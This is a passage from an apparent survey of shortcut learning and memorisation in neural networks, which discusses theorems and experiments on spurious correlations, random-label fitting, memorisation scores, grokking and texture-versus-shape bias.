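The condition $q \ll 1/\log d$ means that the minority share goes to zero as the inputs get longer. Phase II requires this condition because the weight on $x_3$ keeps growing only while $1 - \psi(M)$, which is about $e^{-M}$, exceeds $q$. The proof follows $M$ up to about $\log\log d$, where $e^{-M}$ equals $1/\log d$, so $q$ has to be smaller than $1/\log d$. An actual dataset has a fixed minority share and a fixed input size, so it's hard to say whether the 5% in Waterbirds would count as vanishing. The analysis of Phases Ia and Ib doesn't need the condition, so the shortcut takes an early lead for any constant $q$ below one half.

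If $q$ stays constant, $M$ eventually overshoots the point of balance, the weight on $x_3$ starts to shrink, and the signal gets another chance. LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for what happens next is preliminary, as they say themselves. They simulated networks of ten neurons on inputs with $d = 100$. For large enough $q$, several neurons picked up the XOR after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network split into two parts, and minority accuracy became high. (If large networks also split like this, it would help explain why retraining only the last layer can repair them.)

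They also solve an idealised version with a single neuron. Without any signal, the margin settles at $M^* = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$. A small signal of size $s$ then grows exponentially and overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

$$\tau = \frac{\log(\sqrt{M^*}/s)}{2q(1-q)M^*}$$

For $s = 0.01$, with time again measured as learning rate multiplied by steps, this time is 13 for a minority share of 10%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. On this account, the network does eventually learn the core feature, but the time it takes grows almost in inverse proportion to the minority share. There is still no proof for the full network with constant $q$.

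### Two theorems about different moments

Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations alone do not always lead to poor generalisation, and that the damage comes from combining them with memorisation. The XOR model shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Its network fails almost completely on the minority even though it never trains on the same example twice, so memorisation can't account for its errors.

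| | Bayat and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
| Core feature | One input coordinate | Product of two coordinates |
| Training data | A fixed set | New examples at every step |
| Minority share | Constant, anything below 49.9% | Shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ |
| Moment described | Minimum of the penalised loss | After a set number of steps |
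| Minority examples in training | All correct | Almost all wrong |

The results are compatible because they describe different points in training. In both models, minority examples push the network away from the shortcut. Once the network has memorised these examples, they have no error left and stop pushing. In the XOR model they keep pushing, but there are too few of them to have much effect before training ends. Where neither obstacle applies, as in Bayat and colleagues' noise-free run or the XOR simulations with a larger minority, the network learns the core feature.

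The Waterbirds network described earlier went through something like both stages. After one pass through the data, it failed on the worst group in both training and test, which resembles the XOR network at the end of its run, when the shortcut dominates and nothing has been stored. After 300 passes, it fitted every training image but got only 60% of the worst test group right. A storage account predicts this pattern, although 60% is far better than Theorem 2.2 would allow. Bayat and colleagues also found more direct signs of storage among the minority images of Waterbirds. The comparison is loose, since the Waterbirds network was pretrained and much deeper than either model.

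Neither theorem covers both simplicity bias and memorisation. Theorem 2.2 doesn't address simplicity bias because it concerns a linear classifier on ready-made features, not a network that has to build the core feature. The XOR theorem's setup rules out memorisation, and LaBonte and Muthukumar say that reusing data, among other things, would require other techniques. Their proof also covers only two layers, inputs of $\pm 1$, and one shortcut competing with one core feature. No theorem here yet covers the ordinary case, in which a deep network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset and has to build its core feature while it has the capacity to memorise the exceptions.

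### Harm from a background that predicts nothing

The failures in the linear models and in the XOR model all depend on a correlation between shortcut and label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks can fail under distribution shift without such a correlation.

Zhang and colleagues first trained a network to copy good representations. The teacher was a pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions and performs well under many shifts. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training image. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and compared the two on shifted data, using six teachers and eight datasets. The students did about as well as their teachers on ordinary test images. On shifted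 versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the students closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did even worse on two other datasets, one of which consists of wildlife photographs from camera traps.

Zhang and colleagues reason that spurious correlations in the teacher's representation should hurt both teacher and student, and so can't explain the gap between them. This is a good point, but the student could still learn a shortcut to the teacher's output. Within the training images, a background might correlate with parts of the teacher's representation even where it has nothing to do with the label, and the student could then reproduce those parts from the background.

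Their theoretical model excludes correlation altogether. Each input is a sum of core features and background features, in directions $m_j$ at right angles to one another:

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j\, m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\, m_j$$

In training, all the strengths $z_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and are independent of the label. The core features carry the sign of the label and predict it perfectly, while the background features contain no information about it. At test time, the background strengths lie between $-1$ and 0.

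A two-layer network nonetheless learns the background, because its neurons become selective for one class. If a neuron is active on every example of class $+1$ and on none of class $-1$, only class $+1$ affects its weights. The background is always positive in those examples, so the neuron's background weights grow along with its core weights. If core and background strengths both average 0.5 and all examples count equally, the average push is 0.25 along each core and each background direction. A linear unit responds to both classes, which push its background weights in opposite directions. These pushes cancel, so its average push is 0.5 along each core direction and zero along the background.

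The contamination does no harm during training. At test time, the background turns negative and lowers the input to neurons that should be active, so the network makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network generalises to new data from the training distribution but fails under the shift, even with a penalty on the weights. They also prove that linear networks don't behave this way, so the linear models above could not have shown the effect.

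This background never predicted the label, so it isn't a shortcut, and the network isn't biased in the sense of following a spurious feature. Nor has the network stored particular examples, as in Bombari and Mondelli's experiments. It is harder to judge how often contamination matters in practice. The shift in the model is severe because the test backgrounds take values that never occurred in training, whereas the Waterbirds test set contains the same kinds of lake and forest as the training set. Balanced training data would help distinguish contamination from a shortcut. If every bird appeared equally often on land and water, the background would no longer help a network fit the labels. Contamination could still occur, and would show up as errors on backgrounds missing from the training set, such as a city street.

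## Experiments on storing individual examples

In the linear theory, a network can keep relying on a shortcut because it memorises the training examples that contradict the shortcut. On a dataset like Waterbirds, memorisation is hard to separate from everything else the network learns. Researchers can isolate it by giving every training image a random label. No property of the images then predicts the labels, so a network that fits the labels must have memorised them.

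In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same training recipe both times. It reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and they began to converge sooner on these than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another.

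These results undermined a standard explanation of generalisation, that a network and its training procedure can only produce fairly simple functions, because the network that scored 85.75% could also fit pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ examples that each consist of $d$ numbers. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still cites the random-label results as evidence that a learning algorithm can generalise well without being restricted to simple models.

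When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random. The networks had learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorised the random labels.

Networks can memorise, but they don't necessarily do so on ordinary data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this by training a small network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass over the data. On real images of handwritten digits, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When noise replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty only about as much as chance would produce. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise later. They also found that dropout, which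 switches off random neurons during training, can make noise harder to fit without harming generalisation on real data. But a pattern learned early can be a shortcut. After one pass through Waterbirds, the network described earlier had learned little except the background.

Networks that fit random labels also learn properties of the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports an experiment in which networks were trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second because of these learned properties, but it could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) adds that the early random-label studies give an incomplete picture of memorisation in practice, because they left out data augmentation, the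 standard practice of cropping, flipping and recolouring images during training.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Networks that fit the same random labels might still agree about new images, for instance if each gave a new image the label of the most similar training image and they all measured similarity in the same way. Attri and Guth (2026) tested this in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels and 20 on random pixels. Within each set, the networks trained on identical data and differed only in their starting weights.

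A network's output for an image is a probability distribution $p_m$ over the ten classes. To measure disagreement among $M$ networks, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks are certain of the same class, both terms are zero. If all are unsure in the same way, the terms are equal and cancel. The divergence is large only when the networks are confident of different answers. On Attri and Guth's scale the maximum is 10, and 20 confident networks that guessed independently would average about 8.9.

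Networks trained with true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The same happened with random pixels, where test disagreement closely followed the level expected from independent guessing. Networks trained on photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less than that, so they had something in common, possibly what they had learned about the images. Gu and Tresp had found a similar contrast in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), which they summed up as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize".

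Attri and Guth also measured how many times a network has to see each example in order to store it. They trained on five subsets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded the first pass after which training accuracy reached 95%. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes roughly followed

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

The constant $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, but $a$ differed. The last two columns of the table apply the formula with $b = 75{,}000$ to the smallest and largest subsets.

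| Training data | $a$ | Passes, 3,125 images | Passes, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

True labels need fewer passes in a larger dataset, as expected, since each example helps with the others. Attri and Guth find it surprising that random labels do too, and leave the mechanism open. A fixed start-up period could explain it, because a larger dataset spreads that period over more examples. Multiplied by $n$, the formula gives a total of $an + b$ presentations, which is about 75,000 presentations (700 weight updates) for start-up plus a fixed number per example. The start-up period is nearly the same length in all three conditions, so it may have little to do with storage.

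The evidence is thin. Attri and Guth ran each configuration once and offer the formula only as a summary of their measurements. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, in which networks needed more passes to fit noise as the dataset grew. But they used a different kind of network and different images, and a network running out of capacity should need more passes as the dataset grows.

### Disagreement as a test

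Researchers can test for memorisation by measuring how often networks disagree on new images, which doesn't require labels for those images. The networks all train on the same data, so differences between their answers must come from their starting weights and other random variation in training. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues (2022), whose work Attri and Guth cite, found that disagreement between independently trained networks closely tracks their error on new data.

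However, low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error. Twenty networks that all classify birds by background will all label a gull in a forest as a landbird. They would be wrong on half of the balanced Waterbirds test set without ever disagreeing. Measuring their disagreement there also wouldn't reveal any minority images they had stored, because the stored labels only affect predictions on those training images.

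Disagreement between networks can reveal underspecification, the problem D'Amour and colleagues described, if the networks see inputs for which their solutions give different outputs. If the training data lead every network to adopt the same shortcut, disagreement can't reveal it.

### Leaving one example out

A direct test for storage is to remove an example from the training set, train again and see whether the network still gets it right. Feldman and Zhang turned this into a memorisation score in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). In the notation of Bayat and colleagues, the score of example $i$ in a training set $\mathcal{D}$ is

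$$\text{mem}(i) = \hat{p}_{\mathcal{D}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{p}_{\mathcal{D} \setminus (x_i, y_i)}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label. The first term comes from a network that trained on the example and the second from one that did not. The same formula with a different target example measures the influence of one training example on another, which is why the score also goes by the name of self-influence.

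Computing the score exactly for every training example in Waterbirds would take 4,795 extra training runs, and more to average out the randomness of training. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) estimates the score with far less computation by approximating the network with a model that is linear in its weights, which makes the effect of leaving out an example easy to calculate.

The idealised rules from the Waterbirds example show what the score can detect. The table also includes a network that stores every training label and guesses on all other examples.

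| Rule | Self-influence, majority | Self-influence, minority | Disagreement on new images | Accuracy on new minority images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Background with exceptions | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Shape, perfect | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Storage and guessing | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 50% | 50% |

Unlike training accuracy, self-influence distinguishes the background rule with exceptions from the shape rule. But the plain background rule also scores 0 throughout, because it gets the minority images wrong whether or not it trained on them. A low score therefore points to the shape rule only if the network also fits the training set.

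Bayat and colleagues used TRAK to estimate self-influence for an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds. Minority images had higher scores than majority images of the same class. This is consistent with the network learning a rule based on the background and memorising the exceptions, and with the drop in worst-group accuracy from training to test that Sagawa and colleagues found.

The scores alone don't prove that the network stored these images because of a shortcut. Minority images break the background rule, but they are also rare, and a network may have to store rare images even when it has learned the right feature. The score can also be too low when an image has a near-duplicate in the training set, because leaving out one copy makes little difference.

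### Does storing examples harm learning?

In Theorem 2.2 of Bayat and colleagues, storing individual examples removes the pressure to learn the core feature. Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that storage can also be necessary for good accuracy. Natural data often have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each very rare. A training set may include just one photograph of a bird with unusual plumage. A learning algorithm can't distinguish a rare kind that will recur from an oddity with the wrong label. If it doesn't fit isolated examples, it gets the rare kinds wrong when they recur.

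An algorithm can lose substantial accuracy by not fitting examples that are the only ones of their kind in the training set. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each making up one in 10,000 examples, and the training set has 10,000 examples. About 368 of these kinds will appear in it exactly once, and together they make up 3.7% of new data. If nothing else in the training set indicates their labels, an algorithm that ignores single examples has to guess on that 3.7%.

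What a network stores about one picture can help with new pictures that closely resemble it, which qualifies the earlier statement that it doesn't help with new ones. Feldman and Zhang found the benefit of memorisation especially among visually similar training and test images. On Waterbirds, the benefit depends on what the network stored about a minority image, because an unusual plumage might recur in new images but the exact arrangement of leaves behind one bird is unlikely to.

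Bayat and colleagues show with a small regression task that storage can be harmless or harmful in otherwise similar data. The target is a function of one core input plus some random error. Each example also has extra inputs that contain only noise, which a model can use to identify that example. The researchers trained models until they fitted the data almost perfectly, at three levels of this input noise:

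- **Good**, at a noise level of $10^{-4}$. The model learned the true function and used the extra inputs to store the leftover errors. Its predictions had sharp spikes at the training points but were accurate elsewhere.
- **Bad**, at $10^{-3}$. The model relied more on the extra inputs and learned the true function only in part.
- **Ugly**, at zero. The model had no extra inputs in which to store the errors, so it bent the function itself to pass through every training point, and its predictions on new data were poor.

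In their classification model, the classifier learned the core feature when there was no example-specific noise, but in this regression setting the same condition gave the worst result. The regression targets contain errors, which no function of the core feature can fit without distortion. Storage therefore does the least harm when something must be stored and there is a separate place to store it.

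### Rules and facts

A language model needs both kinds of learning. It can produce "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but it has to store the fact that "go" becomes "went". (Some of what language models store is unwanted, such as the answers to benchmark questions.) Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this combination in a model simple enough to solve. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is

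$$y = \begin{cases} \text{sign}\big(w_\star \cdot x / \sqrt{d}\big) & \text{with probability } 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{(a rule)} \\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \quad \text{(a fact)} \end{cases}$$

The learner receives neither the weights $w_\star$ nor any indication of which examples are facts. Its memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that it gets wrong. Its generalisation error is the share of new inputs that it labels differently from the rule. During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but most work on label noise doesn't test whether the learner can recall the noisy labels afterwards.

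A linear classifier can't do well on both measures. If it followed the rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, but fitting the facts pulls its weights away from the rule. Farné and colleagues found no weight penalty strength that made both errors reasonably low.

Kernel regression can do both. It predicts a label from a weighted sum of similarities $K(\rho)$ between the new input and each training example, where the overlap $\rho$ is close to 0 for two different inputs and about 1 for an input and its copy. In the limit of large $d$, only two properties of the kernel matter:

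$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

The first quantity measures how strongly predictions respond to small overlaps between different inputs. The learner picks up the rule from many examples through this response. The second measures the extra response when two inputs are identical. This extra response lets the learner store a fact with almost no effect on other predictions, much as the noise inputs did in Bayat and colleagues' models.

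For a squared loss, Farné and colleagues calculated the balance at which the learner recalls every fact and also generalises as well as any kernel of this type can:

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

When 10% of the labels are facts, the best ratio is about 1.03. With a higher ratio, the learner needs a weight penalty to generalise equally well, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. With a lower ratio, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less accurately. Even at the best ratio, generalisation error falls like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ as $\alpha = n/d$, the number of examples per dimension, grows, while the best possible learner of the rule would achieve $1/\alpha$.

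These kernels have fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its own. To see what difference this makes, Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10 with 6,144 training images. They labelled cats $+1$ and dogs $-1$, and gave random labels to the remaining 1,228 images, which were automobiles. They trained whole networks on this set, froze the hidden layers and refitted the last layer with weight penalties of different strengths. They measured generalisation on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

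With features from an untrained two-layer network, the last layer could store all the random labels, but the version with the lowest test error misclassified a substantial share of those examples. When the two-layer network was trained, the version with the lowest test error had better recall and test accuracy, but some of the trade-off between the two remained. With features from a trained four-layer network, the trade-off disappeared, because the last layer with the lowest test error also classified every automobile correctly. Farné and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to depth alone, and they can't yet explain how training produces such features.

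The experiment shows that a learned representation can support both a rule and stored exceptions, but the task contains no shortcut. The random labels are on automobile images, so a network can store them without interfering with how it tells cats from dogs. On Waterbirds the exceptions are also birds, and the network needs to learn from them rather than store them separately. A network can therefore memorise every minority image and still learn a bad rule.

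### When storage gives way to general features

More data or longer training can sometimes shift a network from storing examples to computing general features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) observed this directly in a model whose hidden layer has only two numbers, small enough to draw on a page. Their paper, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, appeared on the Transformer Circuits site, where Anthropic researchers report studies of how networks compute.

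Each input had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero with a probability of 99.9%. The model had to compress the input into the two hidden numbers and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^\top h + b)$$

With a small training set, the model placed the training examples at the corners of a regular polygon in the hidden plane, while the directions for individual features looked disordered. Henighan and colleagues describe this as treating each data point as a feature. With a large training set, the model instead represented five of the actual features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Test loss rose and then fell as the dataset grew between these two regimes.

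The general features appeared at about 5,000 training examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the study, found the same regimes but saw general features only from about 20,000 examples. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how often features occurred, and found that models learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the weight penalty did not affect when the transition occurred. In another run he repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, and the model stored it in place of one of the five general features. Even a model this small can therefore store an individual example while also representing general features. Henighan and colleagues call their investigation very preliminary, and it isn't clear how far it applies to large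 networks.

Grokking is a similar change over training time. Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022) for networks that fit their training data early but generalise only much later. One of their tasks was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network trained on part of the addition table and had to fill in the rest. Long after it fitted the training entries, its accuracy on the missing ones rose abruptly.

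Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113. The trained network represented the numbers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies $\omega$ and combined them using identities such as

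$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

The network then scored each possible answer $c$ based on $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. This mechanism works for every pair of numbers, including those missing from the training set.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training entries and then gradually built the general mechanism, while accuracy on the missing entries stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when the weight penalty had removed most of what the network had memorised. The penalty may have removed the memorised entries rather than the general mechanism because storing each additional example takes more weight, whereas the same trigonometric mechanism works for the whole table. This explanation is consistent with the earlier comparison of weight norms.

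Neither study tested a distribution shift, because the unseen data were of the same kind as the training data. A general feature learned in place of stored examples can still be a shortcut. For example, water appears behind the bird in 1,241 Waterbirds training images, far more than the ten or so that a feature needed in Jermyn's experiments, so a network has ample opportunity to learn the water background as a general feature.

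## Experiments with planted correlations

With random labels, a network can only memorise individual examples. To study shortcuts, researchers instead use training sets in which more than one general rule predicts the label. They correlate two or more properties of the input, called cues, with the label, train a network, and then test it on inputs where the cues predict different labels. The network's answers show which cue it used.

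Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, modelled their version on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how well people can switch between rules for sorting cards. Suppose the training images fall into three classes:

| Class | Scale | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Square | Red |
| 2 | Medium | Triangle | Green |
| 3 | Large | Ellipse | Blue |

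A network can classify all of these images correctly by scale alone, by shape alone or by colour alone. Its output for a small blue triangle shows which property it uses. An output of 1 indicates scale, 2 indicates shape and 3 indicates colour. None of these outputs is wrong, because the training set doesn't determine which property defines the task.

Three cues with three values each make 27 combinations. Only three of them occur in training, and in only six do all three cues point to different classes, as they do for the small blue triangle. In the other 18, two cues agree. Scimeca and colleagues therefore give a network one score per cue, averaged over all combinations. With $K$ cues of $L$ values each, the score for cue $k$ is

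$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\big]$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image with those cue values. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour. It also scores 33% for scale and for shape, since each of them happens to agree with the colour in a third of the combinations. A score of 33% is therefore no sign that the network uses a cue.

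### Equal cues, unequal use

All the cues in such a training set predict the label perfectly, so statistics alone give no reason to expect a network to use one over another. Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer on simple coloured shapes against a black background, with colour, scale, shape and orientation as the cues. In ten runs with different starting weights, all three kinds of network scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% for the other cues, while ResNet-20 also learned some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks used scale instead.

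The researchers then estimated how complicated each cue is. They trained ResNet-20 at different widths to label the images by a single cue, and looked for the smallest version that misclassified fewer than 1% of the training images. Colour required about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not fit orientation. ResNet-20 used the cues in the same order, as simplicity bias would predict, although the counts come from a single family of networks.

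Networks that had learned to follow another cue could switch to colour when retrained. Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks to follow orientation, scale or shape, using images in which only that cue matched the label. They then shifted the weights by a random amount and trained the networks again on the ambiguous set. As the shifts grew larger, the networks increasingly followed colour. Networks that started out following colour continued to do so even after large shifts.

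On photographs of faces, all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three cues tested could account for the networks' 100% accuracy on new faces with the same combinations of cues as the training faces. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled cue in the photographs, which a conflict test cannot identify.

A similar experiment suggests a way to predict, before training, which of two equally predictive properties a network will favour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on sets where two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. They then measured how accurately a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's hidden layers, could decode each property. The probe decoded colour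 more accurately than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape more accurately than texture when those two did. Probes of untrained networks had given the same order (colour, shape, texture). However, probe accuracy measures what the networks encode, and is only indirect evidence of what determines their answers.

### Texture against shape

Shape outweighed texture in those images, but networks trained on photographs tend to rely more on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet, without planting anything in the training data. Shape and texture go together naturally in ImageNet, since a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make test images in which shape and texture conflicted.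 A ResNet-50 classified one of these, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as an Indian elephant.

They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to four networks and ten people. The people saw each image only briefly, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
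| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. These were a substantial fraction of all answers, because many of the repainted images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures describe an early generation of networks.

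Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the convolutional architecture, whose filters cover small patches, causes the texture bias. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but many ordinary ImageNet images can be classified without it. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% of the repainted images when it was trained and tested on those.

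Texture helps in classifying ordinary photographs. The network trained on repainted images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, though some of that gap may reflect how different photographs look from paintings. The network trained on repainted images was more robust to almost every distortion tested, such as added noise or reduced contrast, but not to blur. Training on both sets together and then fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet brought accuracy on ordinary photographs back up to 76.7%.

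Later work questions how much of the bias is due to texture itself. In a repainted image the texture can cover the whole picture, including the background, which gives it many more pixels than the outline. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues (2022) in which pretrained networks increasingly classified by shape as the background texture faded. It also cites Wolff and Wolff (2022), who found that networks shown two objects with opposing labels tended to classify by the larger one. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on how the test images were made.

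A network that classifies an image by its texture may still have information about shape. Hermann and Kornblith, whose work Hermann and Lampinen cite, found that shape was easier to read than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

### Reliable cues and easy cues

In the experiments so far, every cue predicted the label perfectly or almost perfectly in training. When one cue is more reliable than the other, a good classifier should mostly follow the more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen tested whether networks do this when the more reliable cue is hard to compute.

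Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was a weighted sum of the first 16 numbers. The hard feature was an XOR-type function of the other 16, like the core feature in the XOR model described earlier. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, while the share matched by the easy feature varied from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. After training a five-layer network on 256 examples, the researchers tested its use of each feature on data where the other feature was uninformative.

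When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. But it had already switched to the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time, even though the hard one was right 90% of the time. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 26 examples in 100, and the hard one is right on 18 of those. A network that relies on the easy feature is therefore ten points less accurate than it could be, even on new data from the training distribution. In the structural conflicts described earlier, by contrast, the shortcut improves held-out accuracy.

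Hermann and colleagues separate the two influences. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They constructed data in which each can vary on its own. Every example has a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$, drawn from bell curves centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes. The predictivity of feature $i$ is

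$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The input is a list of 100 numbers that combines the two values along random directions $w_s$ and $w_c$:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. (The researchers also varied availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers, which makes it harder to recover.)

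The best possible classifier for these data also gives the shortcut some weight, so using it is not in itself a fault. When the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut 85%, and the two have the correlation of 0.6 within each class that the researchers chose, the best rule weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier:

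$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is positive when a classifier's decisions agree with the shortcut more than with the core feature. The researchers measure it on a grid of inputs that covers every combination of the two features, including those where they conflict.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias towards the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but one hidden layer of ordinary nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

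That seems to contradict the linear theory, but Bayat and colleagues' classifier could use noise inputs to memorise the exceptions. The inputs here contain only the two features, so a linear model can't memorise them. Memorisation doesn't easily explain the nonlinear networks' bias either, because the 3,200 examples differed only in $z_s$ and $z_c$.

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account for very wide two-layer networks. Let $a_i$ be the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with predictivity. Linear networks show no bias for any values. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are biased towards the more available feature when

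$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

This always holds when two features are equally predictive but differ in availability. When the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature is 90% predictive, it holds once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The result rests on several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. It is better read as a prediction of the bias's direction than of its size.

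The same pattern appeared in images. Shown a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object, even when that object's colour predicted the label less reliably. On images from Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than the best possible classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images. The background evidently lowers accuracy more than its correlation with the label can explain, partly because it fills most of the image.

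Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside a constructed dataset, because availability has to be measured in the network itself. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label, so the measurement partly reflects predictivity. The measurement can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. On Waterbirds, most training images show landbirds, and this imbalance also acted as a shortcut.

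### A handful of examples

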